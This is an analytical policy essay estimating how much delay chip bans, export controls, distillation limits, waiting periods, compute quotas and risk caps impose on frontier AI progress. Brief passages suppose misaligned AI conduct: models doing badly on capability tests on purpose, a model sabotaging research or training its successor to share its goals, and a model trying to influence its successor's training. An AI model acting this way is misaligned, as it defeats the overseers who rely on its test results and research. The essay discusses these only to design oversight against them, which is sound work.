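A ban on selling finished chips takes longer to have an effect, because chips that customers have already received still go into service over the next quarter or two. Developers then have to train a new model on whatever hardware they have. One informed guess, from an online forum, is that buying and installing chips takes 6 to 12 months and developing a model with them takes another 6 to 18. Its author concludes that chip controls affect AI systems after about one to two years, although the upper ends of those ranges add up to two and a half.

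The same author expects controls on chip-making machines to take much longer to have an effect, with controls imposed in 2025 reducing chip output in the late 2020s and affecting AI systems around 2030. This roughly fits Epoch AI's account of how long projects take from planning to output. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and with installation and the time needed to reach good yields, upgrading a factory takes about two years. A ban on new orders would therefore leave chip output unchanged for about two years. If the ban also stopped machines already on order, it could start to reduce output after 6 to 12 months.

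A ban on building data centres falls in between. Epoch AI puts the usual lead time at one to two years for a site costing several billion dollars and two to three years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Projects already under way would keep opening unless the ban stopped them too. Chip factories would also keep producing, and owners could use the new chips to replace older ones in existing buildings or ship them abroad. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* criticises, would ban both the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports.

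Adding Epoch AI's lead times to the forum estimate of 6 to 18 months for building a model gives these rough lags:

| Measure | Fewer chips running | First model trained with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales of finished chips | 3 to 6 months | 9 months to 2 years |
| Ban on new data-centre projects | 1 to 3 years | 1.5 to 4.5 years |
| Ban on new orders for chip-making machines | about 2.5 years | 3 to 4 years |

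Research experiments would suffer sooner than these dates suggest, since they don't have to wait for a full training run. But a worldwide stop to chip production would affect the leading developers later than the formula implies, because they could take over chips that others use now. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with no new chips, they could quadruple their compute in a year by raising their share of the existing stock to 60 to 80%. They wouldn't get that much, because Google and Meta own about a third of the stock and need it themselves. But Anthropic has already agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another.

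Lead times also get longer as projects grow. Developers can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. An order of around $300 billion would require new cutting-edge factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It projects that a trillion-dollar cluster will arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as recent growth would suggest.

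If that is right, the chip stock would also grow more slowly without a stop, so a stop would remove less compute. With *G* at 2, a 12-month stop leaves half of the stock that would otherwise exist, instead of 40%. But Epoch AI notes that lead times can shrink when someone is willing to pay. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and the extra delay per tenfold increase could be as little as four months.

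### Chips that cannot train

An ordinary stop to chip production leaves all existing chips available for training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which is meant to address this. Two co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

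Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models to answer requests. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and manufacturers could set them up to run only approved models. One version builds the design and learned parameters of a single approved model into the circuits. Chips with a built-in model already exist, but few buyers want them while new models keep replacing old ones. Governments would register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody trains on them, and phase them out as the new chips arrive. The stock of compute usable for training would stop growing and then shrink, while the compute available to users could keep increasing.

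Holliday speaks of a pause of "maybe 10 years". Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume that the United States and China both want the pause, as long as each can verify that the other is complying.

They argue that a pause could be verified because cheating would take so many chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond it. Chips can also be traced through sales and tax records. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development. In Mint, the three add that the pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips, and that governments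 may lack the patience to sustain it.

The supply side of the plan looks plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that a complete halt to new chip production is feasible because there are so few factories and suppliers, and that secret factories for frontier chips are impossible today. China could not easily fill the gap. The think tank IFP estimates China's AI chip output at 1 to 2% of American production in 2026.

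The ten years are harder to defend. Suppose a forbidden run takes 300,000 chips today and software efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated for recent years. The same run would take about 570 chips after five years and about one after ten. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the run would still take about 5,200 chips after ten years, which might be possible to detect. The pause would slow software research by taking away the chips for experiments, but AI systems running on inference-only chips could still work on better training methods. How much they could achieve without large experiments depends on whether compute or labour limits AI research, which is disputed.

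*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime that also restricts research into more capable AI and into distributed training, which spreads a training run over many sites. The regime would leave inference unregulated until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters of chips, and the paper warns that this may be prohibitively difficult.

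## What export controls have cost Chinese AI developers

The American controls on chip exports to China have been in force since October 2022, long enough to leave some evidence of their effect. They slow AI development only in China, and American companies reach each new milestone first, so the delay here is how much later Chinese developers reach a capability than they would have with free access to chips. Researchers estimate it by collecting cases of late or relocated training runs, calculating how much a compute shortage should slow development, and measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones.

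### The controls and their leaks

The US export rules of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. The US government expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The American and Dutch governments had kept ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines since 2019. In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

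Each round of export controls up to April 2025 leaked, as Heim describes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, slightly modified chips that were still legal to sell, and DeepSeek's rise depended on them. News of the memory ban got out in July 2024, five months early, and Chinese firms stockpiled enough memory for several years. The biggest leak came from TSMC, which made about 3 million chip dies that Huawei had ordered through a proxy company. Heim estimates their combined computing power at about that of a million H100s. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, that is roughly a seventh of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2024.

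In January 2026 the US government loosened its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences and began to decide case by case. Shipments to China may not exceed half the equivalent shipments to American users, and every chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff. Some researchers think the policy would let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The H200 is about six times as powerful as Nvidia's H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy.

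Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy H200s, to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers and research nonprofit. Tang and Tran describe reports of a softer policy, in which Beijing approves some imports if the company also buys a minimum share of Chinese chips. Chinese firms still needed compute, so in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. In the autumn the Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers.

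### Late models and rented chips

Few cases are documented because companies seldom explain why a model is late. The clearest recent one is Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its planned releases because it had lost access to advanced chips in Asian data centres. The timing fits the new rental rules, but the delay is measured against Zhipu's own plans, which can change for other reasons. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's, which takes engineering time, but the move may be due as much to Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips as to American rules.

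Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is evidence against a long delay from export controls. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it in July as performing near the frontier while costing 40% less. According to the White House, Moonshot trained it on GB300s, some of Nvidia's best chips, which it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, the controls led Moonshot to train the model abroad but probably did little to delay it.

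Renting servers abroad also creates difficulties, though companies have found ways to keep them small. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to use about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives.

Heim also thinks that most of the damage falls outside flagship models. He compares chips to production lines, since a factory with only a few can still make one excellent product but not much else. By that argument, a shortage would mostly reduce the number of experiments, smaller models and customers that a company can support. It can also change how developers work. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that a lack of chips and good data led some Chinese labs to train on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, "just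 to be fast", instead of building their own infrastructure. A company that does this may still release its model on schedule, so no delay would be visible.

### What a sixteenfold disadvantage is worth

Compute ratios can be used to estimate the American lead without relying on anyone to admit that a model is late. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP concludes that this should put American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All three figures are modelled.

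A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

An eightfold ratio is three doublings and gives a lead of 9.75 months. Halving the American advantage to eightfold therefore shortens the lead by only a quarter.

The rate of 3.25 months per doubling assumes that Chinese developers' methods are as good as American ones on the same date. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present position once its effective compute has grown 16-fold. At 3.25 months per doubling, that takes 13 months, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that software efficiency has grown 3.5-fold a year. Together these make 17.5-fold growth a year and a lead of just under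 12 months, so 13 months is about right. If Chinese methods lagged as far behind as Chinese models, only the growth in compute would help close the distance, and the lead would be about 21 months.

Other sources give different ratios. IFP's own 2026 report on pacing gives a tenfold advantage, citing forthcoming work, and a present lead of about 8 months. It adds that stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by about 7 months, a figure it attributes to an unnamed US industry source. That would make the lead about 15 months for a tenfold ratio, or 4.5 months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five. The table applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling to these and other ratios, and assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead.

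| American compute ÷ Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50 | 18.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 100 | 21.6 months | 10.8 months |

American chip output is 50 to 100 times China's, so the last two rows show what would happen if China had only the chips it can make. The ratio of compute in use is much lower because China also gets compute through licensed sales, smuggling, orders that foreign chip factories fill for Chinese front companies, and renting. Going by the table, these sources shorten the lead from compute alone by about 5 to 9 months. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Losing that share would mean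 losing 1.6 doublings of compute, a similar setback of about 5 months.

### What distillation gives back

Distillation works because the most expensive part of building a frontier model is now also the easiest to copy. Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer can instead train directly on the successful answers of someone else's model and skip most of the failed attempts.

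DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments because there was little other evidence, but they are a shaky basis for a figure in months. A small model can gain a lot by learning from a much larger one, whereas a company near the frontier wants to improve a large model that already does most things well.

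Chinese developers are collecting such data on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them had exchanged about 16 million messages with Claude, mostly on coding in the case of MiniMax, which accounted for roughly 13 million. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five firms over five months. These counts do not measure how much the resulting models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what the firms in the February disclosure had asked for and judged the impact "very mixed". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier outputs give a new reasoning model a very good start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress.

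Dependence on distillation also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent labs distil because they lack data, and that China's large technology firms need distillation much less. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it.

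Chip controls still matter when Chinese developers can distill American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's point that harvesting and training on this scale takes substantial compute. IFP adds that the smaller the Chinese model is relative to the American one, the less it can learn through distillation. If so, distillation would recover less than half of the lead at the larger ratios in the table, and tighter controls would be worth somewhat more than the right-hand column shows.

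Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction, which is something like an experiment on the question. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. One way around them is already open, because any customer can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses. If IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow to around a year as Chinese developers release models trained without the harvested data. If Beren is right, the gap should barely change. The result will be hard to interpret because the rules on renting chips abroad tightened in the same months.

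### How far behind Chinese models are

The measured gap between models depends on the test and the date. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier reached the trailing developer's current score. The forward-looking gap, how long the trailing developer will take to reach today's frontier, is a forecast.

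Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a study that NDTV covered in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with leading companies' closed models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons for open and closed models.

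| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight and frontier closed models, most of 2025 | about 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, data to September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
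| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so open-weight models are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. All the figures are also based on release dates. ChinaTalk's author adds about two months to the American lead on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

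A single release can change the gap sharply. In September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those months, which explains some of the change.

A gap measured in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose a Chinese model is 9 ECI points behind the frontier. If the frontier has been gaining 15 points a year, it passed the Chinese model's score about seven months ago. At 29 points a year, it passed that score less than four months ago. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about that much after October 2025, so part of the narrowing that the AI Security Institute found may come from faster progress at the frontier.

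### How much of the gap the controls explain

The delay caused by the controls equals the measured gap only if Chinese developers would have been level with American ones without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, a few months after the first controls, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before them.

There are good reasons to think China would have trailed even without export controls. *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that limited capital, alongside export controls, constrains Chinese labs, especially startups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

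Some of the gap may be the time it takes to reproduce what American labs release. *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after a new American model or feature. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that part of the lag is a wait for suppliers' exclusive data deals with leading labs to expire, since only then can others buy the same data and train on it. Extra chips would not remove that part of the lag. Western groups need a similar amount of time to reproduce a breakthrough when they have little information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

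The estimated delay depends heavily on how much compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls, as two rough calculations show. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budgets would buy 1.6 times as much compute without the controls. At 3.25 months per doubling, the delay is about 2.2 months, or about one month if distillation recovers half of it. The second calculation assumes that without the controls the compute ratio would have been 4, the same as the spending ratio, instead of 16. The controls then account for two doublings, a delay of 6.5 months from compute alone and about 3.3 months after distillation.

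The smaller result is probably too low because it treats budgets as fixed, and companies that could buy as many good chips as they wanted would surely have spent more on them. The larger result compares a spending estimate for 2025 with a compute estimate from late 2026. It also counts everything that spending doesn't explain as an effect of the controls, including the effect of Beijing's own import restrictions. The best estimate seems to be a delay of a few months, compared with a measured gap of about seven months.

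These estimates concern the controls as enforced, including their leaks, and changes in enforcement can shift the numbers quickly. When the United States threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

The controls also leave more chips for everyone else, because demand exceeds supply. But a million H200s is about 3% of the computing power that chip makers were on course to add worldwide in 2026, so selling them to China would hardly change when American companies reach the next milestone.

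### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

Critics say the controls backfire. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, Graylin and Triolo (2025) argued that the controls had encouraged Chinese self-reliance and innovation, and that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had effectively closed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who would like to sell more chips to China, also says the controls have failed. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for tightening them. Measurements don't support the claim that the gap had closed, because on Epoch AI's index it has stayed at four months or more since 2023.

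The argument that export controls encourage Chinese self-reliance is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek has developed efficient methods and moved to Huawei chips, as one would expect of a company that cannot rely on American supplies. But according to ChinaTalk, Chinese efficiency innovations also benefit American companies, which can test more ideas because they have more compute.

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 suggests that looser controls would not have stopped the push for Chinese chips. When it was offered the H200, it told its companies to hold off. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales policy did not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own supply, and that H200 imports might serve as a stopgap while Chinese factories expand. But Beijing may have become cautious because of the controls imposed since 2022, and there is no way to test how it would have acted without them.

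Chinese chip-making has progressed slowly so far, and memory is a serious obstacle. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the value of the export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls limit China in the period that matters. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have hastened that while costing American firms sales. If, purely for illustration, Chinese output of AI computing power grew fourfold a year and American output 2.5-fold, a 50-fold American lead in production would take about eight years to close.

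## Waiting periods and compute quotas inside AI companies

Waiting periods and compute quotas can slow a company down even if it can buy all the hardware it wants. Both apply to the companies at the frontier, so the delay they cause is how much later anyone reaches a capability, provided no rival outside the rules gets there first.

### The 60-to-90-day proposal and the 14-day trial

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period that would start when a company finishes training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A government agency could later lengthen it substantially. He sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and the waiting period as a way to draw a line across it. At the harmless end, Anthropic has for years used models to speed up the mathematics on its chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor,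 which would build the next one, with no human understanding the process.

Anthropic's own trial is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on more capable models. Work on alignment and security is exempt. According to The Straits Times, the company may lengthen the wait over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei recommends the longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

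### What one wait costs

Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during the wait with the best model the company has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it.

Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did. If researchers must wait 60 days to use it, they make as much progress with the old model in that time as they would have made in 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 12 days. Ten such waits in a row, each for a model that makes research 25% faster than the last, would delay them by 120 days in total.

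In a simpler calculation, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He means this as a generous estimate of what Anthropic is offering, and it is very generous. If research continued during the waits and each new model made it 25% faster, the six waits would delay progress by about 17 days in total.

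The number of models matters less than the total speed-up. Let *w* be the waiting period, *m*₀ the factor by which AI speeds up research when the rule starts, and *m*₁ the factor when the milestone arrives. Each wait costs *w* × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). Added up over many small improvements, these losses approach a ceiling:

delay ≤ *w* × ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a 60-day wait, the ceiling is 42 days if AI's contribution to research speed doubles before the milestone, 138 days if it grows tenfold, and 276 days if it grows a hundredfold.

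This is why the measure gains more time in a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from AI that automates coding to AI far beyond human ability. If AI never speeds up research much, the old model is nearly as useful as the new one, and waiting for the new one causes almost no delay. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, since people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid may accept a rule that they expect to slow very little.

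### Two estimates from one model

Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock time different milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Each day of waiting delays SAR by roughly a day, TED-AI by nearly two and superintelligence by a little over two. Later milestones are delayed more because AI speeds up research more and more. Under the ceiling formula, a 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by 37 days only if AI speeds up research at least 14 times as much at superintelligence as when the rule begins. Nobody has measured a speed-up of that kind, so the estimate depends on the model's forecast of it.

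Longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait delays progress by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and their 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. Progress is slower under a longer wait, so fewer improvements pile up unused each day.

Lifland's assumed start date of January 2027 matters because only the speed-up after it counts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If it does, a law that Congress passes in the summer would miss a good part of the acceleration it was meant to slow. The figures for the 14-day trial also assume that a company continues it throughout takeoff. If the company does, Lifland thinks the trial would delay dangerous capabilities more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, during which research continued.

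He would like a longer wait than Amodei proposes. The AI Futures Project has an online policy explorer where anyone can change the rule and follow an example trajectory.

### Which models have to wait

Lifland's weakest assumption is probably that the rule covers every improvement. Amodei's proposal applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would not cover the small improvements that companies make continuously.

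annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a test that companies would find hard to avoid by splitting a big improvement into small ones. A model would have to wait if it is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. The small steps therefore add up until they cross the line.

Even this test can make a waiting period much shorter than it looks. Suppose "substantially" means more than 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the old trend of 15 points a year, the frontier gains about 2.5 points in 60 days, so a newly trained model would be within 3 points of the one that had just completed its wait, and the company could use it immediately. At 29 points a year, the frontier gains 4.8 points in 60 days, and the effective wait would be about 22 days. The threshold would shorten the wait less if progress sped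 up, but at today's speeds it could cancel most of the delay in the table above.

annawang also describes how to time the wait. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Nobody may use that checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days has passed. The number starts at 10 and could rise to 90. Further training changes the weights, so an improved version needs a new hash and a new wait. In an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

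The developer may keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that better algorithms would accumulate unused.

A hash proves when a set of weights existed, but not what employees did with them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's 14-day rule, and that the company itself decides where capabilities research ends and exempt safety work begins. Much research is both. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

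Evaluators working inside the companies could see what the new model does in those 14 days, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. But according to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what the model does.

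### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative options for American regulation, including compute quotas. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training runs, experiments and AI research agents. The project models the quotas as starting at the Automated Coder milestone, and assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities research effectively gets 10%.

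The size of the cut depends on how much of its compute a company used for capabilities research before the quotas. Suppose it used 60%, so that the quotas cut this sixfold, to 10%. Because the quotas are percentages, research compute keeps growing as the company buys more chips. Once total compute has grown sixfold, the company has as much research compute as it had just before the rule began, along with better models and methods. From then on, it can do at least as well as it would have done from the start date without the rule. The delay therefore can't exceed the time total compute takes to grow sixfold.

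The table gives this ceiling for the recent growth rates of training compute (fivefold a year) and chip output (about 2.5-fold).

| Share left for capabilities research (60% before) | Cut | Longest delay, compute growing fivefold a year | Longest delay, compute growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10% | 6-fold | 13 months | 23 months |
| 5% | 12-fold | 19 months | 33 months |

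A fixed quota therefore buys at most one to two years if safety research leaks as much as the project assumes, and somewhat more if none leaks. These limits would be higher if chip supply grew more slowly. They also explain why ChinaTalk expects American companies that give up a large share of their compute to lose less ground than people think, since each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last.

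To get more time, a government would have to keep tightening the quota. With total compute growing fivefold a year, the share for capabilities research would have to fall from 10% to 2% after one year just to keep the compute it uses constant. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models, including ones still inside the companies, and adjust the quotas accordingly. Companies might make their models do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could catch this, for instance by training the models further on the tested tasks to see what they can really do.

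Most of the months gained from compute quotas come at fairly low levels of capability. A cut in compute slows every stage of takeoff by a similar factor, and the early stages would last longest even without quotas. If the quotas doubled the length of every stage, an early stage of 12 months would gain 12 months and a later one of 4 months would gain only 4. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain more time in the later stages, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI could help with alignment.

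Auditors with broad access to a company could check how it uses its chips, which is easier than judging what a piece of research is for. But a company can disguise capabilities research as work for customers. It could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data and then buy back the best results, so that the chips would count as serving a customer. It could also train on the logs of its ordinary customers. The project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. According to the project, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh enough.

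The project would enforce the safety quota by requiring companies to publish the results. A company that used these chips to improve its models would then pay for the work and share it with its competitors. But useful safety research often needs the company's best models and code, which it would be reluctant to publish, so a strict rule could push researchers towards less relevant experiments. The project suggests letting auditors approve redactions and starting the quota at about 5%, which is small enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went into capabilities. The quota could rise to 25% once the arrangement works. Companies could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

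The simplest form of the quota is a pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. The project sees this as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. But companies could generate training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

### Research with older models only

Another of the August options, a nine-month minimum age for models used in research, works as a much longer waiting period. Training and experiments could continue at full scale, so the rule removes only the benefit of better AI assistance. If the frontier gains 29 ECI points a year, the models used in research would be about 22 points behind the newest ones, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

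If a 90-day wait produces the 5-month delay at the upper end of Lifland's range for TED-AI, a proportional estimate for a 270-day wait is roughly 15 months. The true figure should be lower because longer waits add less delay per day. The same reasoning gives at most about nine months for SAR, since each day of waiting delayed it by about one day.

With a waiting period, progress would be faster at low levels of capability than under the quotas and slower at high levels. In the same example of a 12-month stage followed by a 4-month stage, if AI's contribution to research speed doubles in the first and grows fivefold in the second, a 60-day wait would add at most about 1.4 months to the first stage and at most about 3 months to the second. The shorter stage lengthens more because the delay depends on how much the models improve during each stage.

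The nine-month rule also has benefits that a delay figure leaves out. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its goals, would have no opportunity to do so for nine months. The public would usually get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the opposite of what happens now.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. The project thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. One way to avoid arguing over each case is to allow AI-assisted safety research only on the chips reserved for published work.

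Companies could make up for the loss in other ways. The rule doesn't limit how many copies of an older model they run, so they could spend more compute on running more of the weaker assistants. Outside firms could also use the newest public model to develop methods and sell them back to the companies, unless the ban covered everyone who works on frontier AI. A fixed capability limit on research models would be stricter than an age limit, because companies could not get past it by waiting. The project considers such a limit realistic for one country acting alone only if it is fairly high.

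### Limits on risk

The last of the August options limits each company's estimated risk rather than its compute or the age of its models. The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company, and each assessor would estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from the company's plans for the coming period. A weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

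A limit of 1% a month is very high. It is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times what the American aviation regulator accepts for a catastrophic failure in an hour of flight. If three companies each ran at the limit for 17 months, the total risk of a catastrophe would be about 40%, as in the project's example. The project still thinks that companies might struggle to stay below 1%, because so much would change so quickly.

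No one can calculate the delay from such a rule in advance, because it depends on what the assessors conclude. A company with strong evidence that its next model is safe could proceed immediately. One that had caught its model trying to influence the training of its successor would have to withdraw the model until the company had a remedy. The time gained would therefore come mostly at high levels of capability, where the assessors would see the most danger. Unlike a quota or a waiting period, the rule would also give companies a reason to choose safer designs, even ones that are ten times less efficient.

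This is also the hardest rule to check. Companies would press the assessors to judge their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. thezvi has a similar worry about the risk assessments in Amodei's proposals, and doubts that anyone could write requirements that would be hard for a determined company to game. A quota is less open to such pressure and abuse because an auditor can count chips. Monthly limits give companies little reason to invest in alignment research that would take years to produce results.

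In August the AI Futures Project called risk limits its best guess at the ideal regime, but expected them to need more preparation than the other options. By December Lifland was directing readers to a newer post from the project, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He disagreed with Amodei about blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and saw more promise in caps on R&D compute.

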